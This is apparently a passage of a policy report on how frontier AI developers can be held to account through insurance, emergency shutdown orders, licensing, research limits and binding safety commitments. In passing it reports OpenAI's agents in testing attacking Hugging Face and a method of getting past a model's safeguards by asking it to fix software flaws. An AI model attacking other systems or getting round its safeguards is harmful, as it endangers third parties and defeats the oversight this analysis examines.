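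Nuclear accidents are also much easier to identify than AI incidents. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which AI incidents an insurance scheme should cover, much like the dispute over whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. But a few rich developers could fund a pool more easily than reactor owners can. Six of them could match the nuclear pool by pledging $2.5 billion each.

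### When an insurer acts as a regulator

An insurer can do much of a regulator's work if it charges more for riskier behaviour, inspects its customers and refuses to cover those that ignore its conditions. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the primary cover for nuclear plants, does the first two thoroughly. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for the problems it finds. It could lose a lot of money at each site, and no competitor can undercut it.

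Trout offers some evidence that nuclear insurers judge risk well. A 1981 study calculated from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums also include profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the insurers may have believed the risk was lower than their prices implied.

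Better evidence that insurers can prevent accidents comes from underground fuel tanks. When an American state closed its public fund for cleaning up leaks, tank owners had to turn to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White estimated that this change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. Insurers had years of data on these leaks and could easily check a tank's age and construction, but they have neither advantage with frontier AI.

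Insurers entering a new market without loss data usually sell small policies and wait to learn the risk from claims. They may even charge too little to win customers and collect data faster. Competition also discourages them from paying for safety research, because once a customer is safer, a rival can offer it a lower price. Trout therefore prefers a single specialist insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders.

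Correlated losses are also hard to insure. Insurers can cover thousands of house fires because few happen on the same day, but a flaw in one popular AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Insurers often respond to correlated losses by leaving the market. Before the September 11 attacks, they commonly covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After paying $32.5 billion for the attacks, many excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply.

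Liability insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame. In research on cyber insurance that Trout cites, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging information hidden after a breach. An AI insurer that did the same would undermine the disclosure laws. Trout argues that clear, strict liability reduces this temptation because it leaves less to argue about in court.

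### The market in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses without mentioning AI. Trout reports that in 2025 brokers still expected these policies to pay for most of the problems seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. But insurers were already adding exclusions. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI.

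Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that by November 2026 AI exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. Erin Kenneally argues in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that many companies have lost cover without knowing it. Her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, so she benefits if they take the problem seriously. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. Courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, which gives policyholders an advantage.

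Specialists are trying to fill the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, the Financial Times reported. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million. Harbor plans to monitor all of a customer's AI agents, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. This would let the insurer observe precautions directly, as Shavell's model requires. However, $10 million can back only small policies.

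These products mostly serve businesses that use AI. Frontier developers have far more to insure and few places to buy cover. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money and creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. Even $300 million is 0.03 percent of $1 trillion. Trout adds that standard policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would not cover many of the disasters that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent.

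Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a strong AI insurance market, mainly so that more businesses will adopt AI. That goal differs from preventing catastrophes, because cheap insurance for everyday mistakes could speed up adoption without making frontier models any safer.

### Requiring developers to insure

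California's SB 53 does not require developers to carry insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with liability for death or injury capped at €2 million. That cap might cover an accident with a delivery robot but not a catastrophe. The Commission left the requirement out of the AI Liability Directive, which it later abandoned.

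Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes requiring insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only against named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies could not exclude weapons of mass destruction or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use captives (insurers they own), because a captive has little reason to challenge its owner. Insurers could also require outside audits as a condition of cover.

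Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies. After talking to several, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the maximum payout each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and to offer little cover above $500 million. At 10 percent, a developer's premiums would add up to the maximum payout in ten years. Trout therefore proposes encouraging developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to create a joint pool, which would cost developers more.

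The largest weakness of this plan is that the policy caps the insurer's losses. With a $2 billion policy, the insurer's expected loss from the trillion-dollar disaster in the example is only $200,000 a year, so it has no more reason to prevent that disaster than an equally likely one costing $2 billion. Trout answers that reducing smaller catastrophes should also reduce the largest ones. This is plausible for weak security or careless testing, which can cause accidents of any size. It is less convincing for an engineered pandemic, which might come without any smaller accident to warn the insurer.

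## Orders to stop, withdraw or limit a model

Insurance pays out after an accident, but money can't undo a harm like a pandemic. To prevent such harm, a government may have to halt a model's training, delay its release, limit who can use it or take it off the market. Fines still matter, but mainly to punish companies that disobey these orders.

The legal tools differ in who has to act first. A government that wants an injunction must sue and persuade a judge. An agency can issue an emergency order itself, and the company must obey before it can challenge the order. Under a licensing system, the developer needs permission before it can release a model. If officials are slow or can't agree on the danger, a developer that needs a licence has to wait, but a model that doesn't need one stays on the market and the public bears the risk.

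### What a court can do

A California judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days and a preliminary injunction within weeks, long before a trial. The judge weighs how likely the plaintiff is to win against the harm each side would suffer. If a statute authorises the injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, California courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut that presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. A developer ordered to switch off its main product could easily show this.

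The company can also appeal immediately. An appeal usually suspends an order to do something, such as installing a safeguard, but not an order to stop doing something. A state that wants quick action therefore has a reason to ask for a halt even when a safeguard would be enough.

The greatest limit on injunctions is that a judge can grant one only for a breach of law. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, so to stop one, a prosecutor would have to show that the developer had broken its own framework or some other law. California relies on older laws for the orders it wants against OpenAI.

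### Powers in Europe, New York and California

| | What justifies the order | Who decides | How fast | How the company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Injunction in California** | a probable breach of law, and more harm without the order than with it | a judge | days or weeks | appeal to a higher court |
| **EU AI Act, Article 93** | the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | the European Commission | no fixed deadline | the EU courts |
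| **New York RAISE Act, as first passed** | an unreasonable risk of critical harm | the developer, then a court if the state sues | before release, if the developer obeys | defence in court |
| **California AB 1 (a bill)** | a critical safety incident; no standard of proof in the sponsor's summary | Office of Emergency Services | no time limit in the sponsor's summary | no procedure in the sponsor's summary |
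| **California SB 27 (a bill)** | none for the basic limits, which apply automatically | the legislature, then the Office of Emergency Services | from April 2027 | ordinary lawsuits against the state |
| **US export controls** | a national-security judgement | the Commerce Department | hours | appeal within the department; very limited court review |

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. The Act sets a specific threshold only for requests to reduce risk, which require an evaluation that has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Oddly, the article requires only that a withdrawal be necessary,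 although withdrawal is a much harsher measure. EU courts also require measures to be proportionate, so they could annul a withdrawal if a milder step would have worked.

The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally has a right to be heard before a decision, except in urgent cases. The provider can then challenge the measure in the EU's General Court, but it stays in force unless the judges suspend it. This process suits a lasting weakness in a model better than an escape in progress. Withdrawal from the European market would still leave the company free to sell the model elsewhere.

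New York's original RAISE Act took a simpler approach by banning developers from deploying unreasonably risky models. According to Gluck, the "critical harm" it was meant to prevent was at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers didn't need official approval to release a model, but they had to judge the risk themselves, and the state might later disagree. Harm that someone else caused with the model's help counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

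The ban covered a company's own use of a model as well as sales, but it exempted training, development and evaluation, so it would not have covered the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But by removing the ban, New York took away its courts' clearest ground for stopping a dangerous release before anyone was hurt.

The Governor of California's November recommendations would give the state an emergency shutdown power and require companies to develop shutdown procedures and have them verified. Verification matters because a company that has never tested its procedures may be unable to carry out a shutdown order.

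AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. Newsweek reports that these orders could suspend a model's training, use or release. They could also make a company disclose information about an incident, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. The orders are meant for critical safety incidents, so the definition of an incident would determine when the state can step in. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack, which inspired the proposal, met SB 53's definition, so an emergency power based on that definition might not have applied to it. AB 1's broader definition would clearly cover such an attack.

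The Office of Emergency Services is used to handling fires and earthquakes, and would have to rely on the evaluators that AB 1 places inside the companies. Even with their help, it would be unlikely to act faster than a developer. OpenAI told members of Congress in September that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an automated safety alert is real. A state order is more likely to matter after a shutdown, when a company wants to restart a model before it understands what went wrong.

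### SB 27 and limits on AI research

SB 27, State Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, addresses a different danger, known as recursive self-improvement. AI systems already help to build their successors, and if they took over most of that work, progress might become too fast for safety research or government to keep up. The bill would slow the largest developers down without waiting for an incident.

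From April 2027, SB 27 would put two limits on developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They could use only a certain share of their computing power for that research, including training runs and the AI agents that help with it. They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to automate their own research. The bill leaves both the share and the waiting period blank for now.

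Suppose the waiting period is three months and a developer finishes a model on 1 June. The developer could test the model and sell it to customers immediately, but its researchers would have to use an older one until September. If the developer retrained the model in August, the three months would start again.

The cap on computing power is looser than it sounds because it is a percentage. If the cap were 40 percent, a company with a million chips could use 400,000 of them for research. If it bought another million to serve more customers, it could use 800,000 for research. The cap would most restrict a company whose research is growing faster than its sales.

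From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could add further limits or require developers to use a minimum share of their computing power for safety. It would base these decisions partly on monthly reports from the companies, but independent checks of those reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, worry mainly that both limits exempt models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below this threshold may be better than the older, larger one that a developer would otherwise have to use while it waits. The developer could then do its research with small models and hardly slow down. Start-ups could also do the restricted research with a large developer's newest model and sell the results to that developer. Even if legislators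 close these gaps, Lifland and colleagues think a delay of about a year is an optimistic estimate.

Automatic limits avoid the hardest question in this area of law, whether a particular model is dangerous enough to stop, but they also slow harmless research. Mowshowitz would have opposed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the state would apply it badly or too aggressively, but now considers that risk worth taking because self-improving AI could be less than a year away. The case for SB 27 depends heavily on that forecast. SB 11, a separate bill introduced on the same day, would go further and impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the moratorium as part of a wider package.

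### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

The only large use of such power so far came from the federal government, under a law that Congress wrote mainly to control exports. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new frontier models and expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, Fortune (2026) reported.

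The government did not publish the order or its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Most of what the public learned at first came from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to the company, this had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

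The letter itself reached the press a few days later. An essay for the Harvard Law Review explains that it rested partly on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. That rule fits badly with a ban covering French engineers and Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which fits the ban better. Anthropic might have argued that its models fell under an exemption for widely distributed software. It is also debatable whether someone who uses a model over the internet, without receiving a copy, has received an export.

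Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Export-control orders of this kind are also hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the usual procedures for court review of agency decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such a lawsuit could easily outlast the model's commercial life. Anthropic complied with the order, objected publicly and negotiated.

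The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. The department had stopped two of the world's most capable models for 18 days without having to show anyone outside the government that they were dangerous.

### A licensing system in practice

The effects spread beyond Anthropic. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to limit the release. In early July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The government completed its testing framework in early August but did not publish it. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that a review under the executive order could take up to 30 days and would focus on advanced hacking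 abilities.

Conner (2026) called the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. Conner argues this most fully in an earlier article published by the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but the steps add up to one. The government sets the standard for a new model, decides who gets early access and influences the release date. The treatment of Anthropic showed the other companies what could happen if they refused a "voluntary" request.

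Conner works for a think tank that strongly opposes the Trump administration, but people with different politics reached the same conclusion. In June, for example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the testing programme as a preapproval system. The administration disagrees, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve AI releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

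Conner seems right about the leading closed models. A company that expects the government to shut down an unapproved release will wait for approval even if no statute requires it. The argument is weaker for the rest of the industry. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download, and might not cover Meta or SpaceX either. Conner's argument also rests mainly on the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI over one summer.

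An ordinary licensing system gives companies protections such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal, but frontier developers have none of these. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* points out that officials could publish a rule on which models must be tested while keeping the tests themselves classified. That would place little burden on the government and let developers know whether their models must be tested.

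### How much evidence an order should need

The argument for stopping a model is strongest when the harm would be irreversible. An order is worth its cost, on average, if

q × H > c × d

Here H is the size of the disaster, q is the chance that the order prevents it, c is the order's daily cost and d is the number of days the order lasts. Suppose that withdrawing a popular model costs its developer and users $50 million a day, and that the disaster would cost $1 trillion.

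| Length of the order | Cost | Chance of preventing the disaster that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| **2 days** | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| **18 days** | $900 million | about 1 in 1,100 |
| **1 year** | $18 billion | about 1 in 55 |

An agency should therefore be able to stop a model for a few days on thin evidence, but should need much more evidence to keep it off the market. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a federal review agency along these lines. The government would bear the burden of proof, and a restriction could last only with a written decision and findings that independent experts had validated. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts would review the result.

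In terms of the formula, Anthropic was disputing the value of q. If other public models could do the same thing, withdrawing Fable prevented almost nothing, so q was close to zero and even a two-day order was a mistake. R Street's *The Fable fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the questions put to Fable were ones that "normal defenders would ask". Commerce might have had better evidence, but it published none.

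Stopping a product too late can be far worse than stopping it too soon. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration let the aircraft keep flying, although its own analysts estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if left unfixed. Less than five months after the first crash, a second in Ethiopia killed 157 people, and the agency grounded the aircraft three days later. Regulators may hesitate to stop a popular product more often than they stop one too soon, and an AI agency would face the same pressure from users and investors.

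### Political misuse

A government that can stop models on short notice can use that power to punish a company. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic over military use of its models and had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the suspicion that the June order was part of this dispute. The secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dismiss, but the evidence is mixed, because the government soon asked OpenAI to hold back a model too and lifted Anthropic's restrictions in under three weeks.

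Conner worries about subtler abuses, such as officials secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or delaying a company's release to help a rival in which the president had invested. Conner still thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a right for Congress to overrule the president.

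The First Amendment may require some of these safeguards. Nobody knows whether courts will treat model weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends designing any licensing system as if they were speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censorship board had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove its case there. A frontier AI agency could follow the same rules, with a short emergency period in which it could act before going to court. This would protect a company the agency disfavoured while still allowing a fast response.

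### Users who depend on the model

Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. The CEPA think tank argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend computer systems, which was the opposite of what the government wanted. It also angered Europeans, who learned that an American official could cut off their tools without warning.

The order's poor design caused part of the damage. Commerce restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so a partial ban became a total one. Limiting hacking-related requests or new customers might have reduced the danger while doing much less damage. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, so most customers could use those instead. The risk of disruption from such orders will grow as hospitals and power companies come to depend on particular models, and regulators could reduce it by requiring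 developers to keep an older model ready as a replacement.

### Weights that are already out

All of these powers depend on the developer still being able to turn the model off. It can do so when customers reach the model through its servers, but it loses control of the weights once it publishes them, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. An order could stop the developer from offering new downloads, but thousands of people might already have copies. The developer also loses control of the weights if thieves steal them.

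The federal exemption for American open-weight models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the review before release is the only chance to stop an open model. Officials can correct a mistake about a closed model after its release, as the Anthropic case shows. Open models have generally been less capable than the best closed ones, so the exemption may do little harm at first. A capability threshold would be safer because it would still exempt weaker open models but cover any that caught up.

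## What makes a developer's own promises binding

A government can stop a dangerous model only if an official notices the danger in time. Developers are better placed to notice it, and they have often promised to hold back models whose safeguards are not ready. Such a promise is a credible commitment if breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it, because rivals, customers and governments then have a reason to believe it.

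### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B each promise to delay any model that fails a safety test. The table shows how well each company does, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A breaks its promise** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B keeps its promise, A gets 4 by breaking its own and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 2 by breaking its own and 1 by keeping it. Whatever B does, A gains 1 by breaking its promise, and the same is true for B. Both therefore break their promises and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept them.

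An expected penalty above 1 for breaking a promise reverses this. Suppose the penalty is 1.5. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 2.5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 1 by keeping its own and 0.5 by breaking it. Both companies then do better by keeping their promises.

Both companies also have to face the penalty for breaking a promise. If only A faces it, A keeps its promise, B breaks its own, and A gets 1, less than the 2 it would have had without a binding promise. So a developer that sincerely wants stricter safety rules may still refuse to bind itself alone.

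### Reputation

A developer that breaks a promise may lose customers, staff and goodwill in government. Its rivals can also retaliate by dropping their own promises. If they do, the developer in the game gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it expects to lose more than it gains if there is always a better than even chance of another round.

Frontier developers may not expect many more rounds of competition. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is for AI to improve AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that expects the next few models to settle the race has little reason to fear later retaliation.

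Employees may be the most effective at holding a company to its promises, because skilled researchers are hard to replace. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the laboratories of "gambling with our lives". One resignation has little effect on a large company, but hundreds might stop a release.

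The easiest way for a developer to escape a promise is to change it openly before breaking it. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise in February 2026, nine months before its $1.75 trillion stock market listing. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth had it kept the promise, but it clearly survived any damage to its reputation.

### Misleading customers and investors

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices. A broken promise isn't automatically deceptive, since the company may have intended to keep it. But a developer makes a false claim if it keeps advertising third-party tests after it has stopped them.

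The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, but it can obtain an order, and a company that breaks the order can face very large fines. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order. Orders depend on politics. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it thought the order burdened innovation.

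State consumer law fills some of the gap, as does SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their frameworks. But a company can put its boldest promises in a separate document from the framework it writes to comply with the law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes itself as voluntary and says that separate compliance frameworks address laws such as SB 53. California might therefore be unable to enforce the policy as an SB 53 framework, although it could still sue if Anthropic falsely claimed to be following it.

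Selling shares to the public makes false claims much more expensive for a developer. Under US securities law, a company is liable to buyers for an important false or misleading statement in the registration document for its shares, even if the mistake was honest. Suppose a developer sells $80 billion of shares, and the price falls to 5 percent below what buyers paid because a safety claim in the document turns out to be false. The buyers could recover up to $4 billion, or 4,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

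Anthropic's filing suggests that pressure from securities law can make a company more candid. In November, the company was franker with investors about how close it was to its threshold for automated research than it had been with the public in August. METR's critical review also appeared in November, so the change can't be credited to securities law alone.

However, securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for taking risks, so a developer can protect itself by warning them about everything. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow development on its own. Investors who have read the filing would have little basis to complain later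 that the company failed to slow down.

A developer can also avoid liability when its promises are vague. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders over a chief executive who had broken the company's ethics code, because the code expressed aspirations rather than facts. Anthropic describes the targets in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work, as goals and not "hard commitments". That wording would help it in a similar case.

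### Contracts

A contract is harder to escape because neither side can change it alone. A bank that buys an AI agent could insist on an outside audit before each new version, with a refund if the developer skips it. The bank would have to prove only that the developer broke the contract, not that it deceived anyone. An investor could pay in stages as the developer meets security goals.

Few customers have both the bargaining power and the motive to demand safety clauses. Most accept the developer's standard conditions, which usually let it change the service and limit what it owes. The developer and customer can also agree to drop a safety clause, and members of the public generally can't object because they aren't parties to the contract.

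Contracts can make safety promises harder to keep. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and the company would still have to pay for much of that if it paused development. A June 2026 memorandum on national security also limits government vendors' freedom to change or interrupt their models without federal approval. An analysis cited by Fudan University links this clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A developer that found a dangerous flaw might therefore need permission to withdraw its model from military use.

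Anthropic sensibly guards against such conflicts by requiring the officer responsible for its safety policy to review major contracts for consistency with it. The policy doesn't guarantee that the officer will prevail if the sales department disagrees.

### Who controls the company

Founders can also give people other than ordinary shareholders the power to say no. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, wanted to reorganise its business in 2025 and needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. In return, it accepted several conditions that October:

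- The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

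These undertakings are stronger than a published policy because OpenAI can't drop them without facing two state officials. But the committee can halt a release without being required to, and most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business when the arrangement began. The arrangement also didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack nine months later, which came from models in testing rather than from a release.

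OpenAI's history shows that a board's formal authority can be weak. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within a week. A board that tried to stop a lucrative model could face a similar revolt.

Anthropic has a similar weakness. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to represent wider interests. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. But Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body.

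Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Shareholders can also sue directors who fail to monitor a company's central risks. Boeing's shareholders did so after the 737 MAX crashes, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The directors' insurers paid the settlement, so the directors themselves had little to lose.

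### The Seoul commitments

The broadest set of voluntary promises dates from May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

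Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted frameworks, so 12 of the 20 signatories have done so. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and missed its own date for finishing it. Companies have a much worse record on the promise to set thresholds, since almost none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded specified a point at which the company would pause.

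Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was honouring them. The complaint was fairly clear, but no official had the job of deciding who was right, and Google faced no further consequences.

The companies' earlier promises, made to the White House in 2023, fared little better. Based on their public disclosures, 16 companies scored an average of 54 percent, and 11 of them scored zero on protecting model weights. A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise, but outsiders couldn't tell which.

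### Anthropic's pause promise

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones, though many readers took the commitment as a firm promise to pause.

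Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that no company could put some of the safeguards it might need in place alone. One executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

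Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It kept its existing safeguards but moved protection against theft by powerful governments to its recommendations for the industry. It also began publishing regular risk reports.

Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised a minimum safety budget. On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. The old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could have triggered a pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy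 v3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic has given up on hard commitments, but he prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release.

In the game's terms, Anthropic feared being the company left with the payoff of 1. That fear is a good reason not to make an unconditional promise, but a weaker reason to drop a promise that already had an escape clause. Anthropic also acknowledges in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

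Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. Some changes added oversight, such as new powers for the trust, while others reduced it. For example, Anthropic now has to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff with regular clearance. It also twice rewrote its threshold for automated research, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, a large boost from AI doesn't meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing.

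Even after the rewriting, Anthropic made the awkward admission in November that it had met the threshold. But meeting the threshold now commits the company to security projects, closer monitoring and externally reviewed reports rather than a pause.

Other developers had moved in the same direction earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but promised to admit any such change publicly and to remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework presented some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

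### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

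The accord had no dates until a meeting at the White House on 3 December. The table is based on the list in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Promise | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | form an internal team to monitor model safety | only that the team exists |
| **31 December 2026** | hire an external auditor | yes, if the company names the auditor |
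| **31 December 2026** | announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | yes |
| **31 January 2027** | have minimum internal standards for those controls | only if the company publishes them |
| **31 January 2027** | "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | only if the company reports the meeting |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it little to do for a year and still meet every date in the table.

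Breaking these commitments carries no penalty. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism, and that "morally binding" was Trump's own description. A company that falsely claimed to have kept its promises could face suits under consumer or securities law. It might also fear informal retaliation from an administration that had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. That fear could deter breaches, but it depends on the president's mood rather than on any rule.

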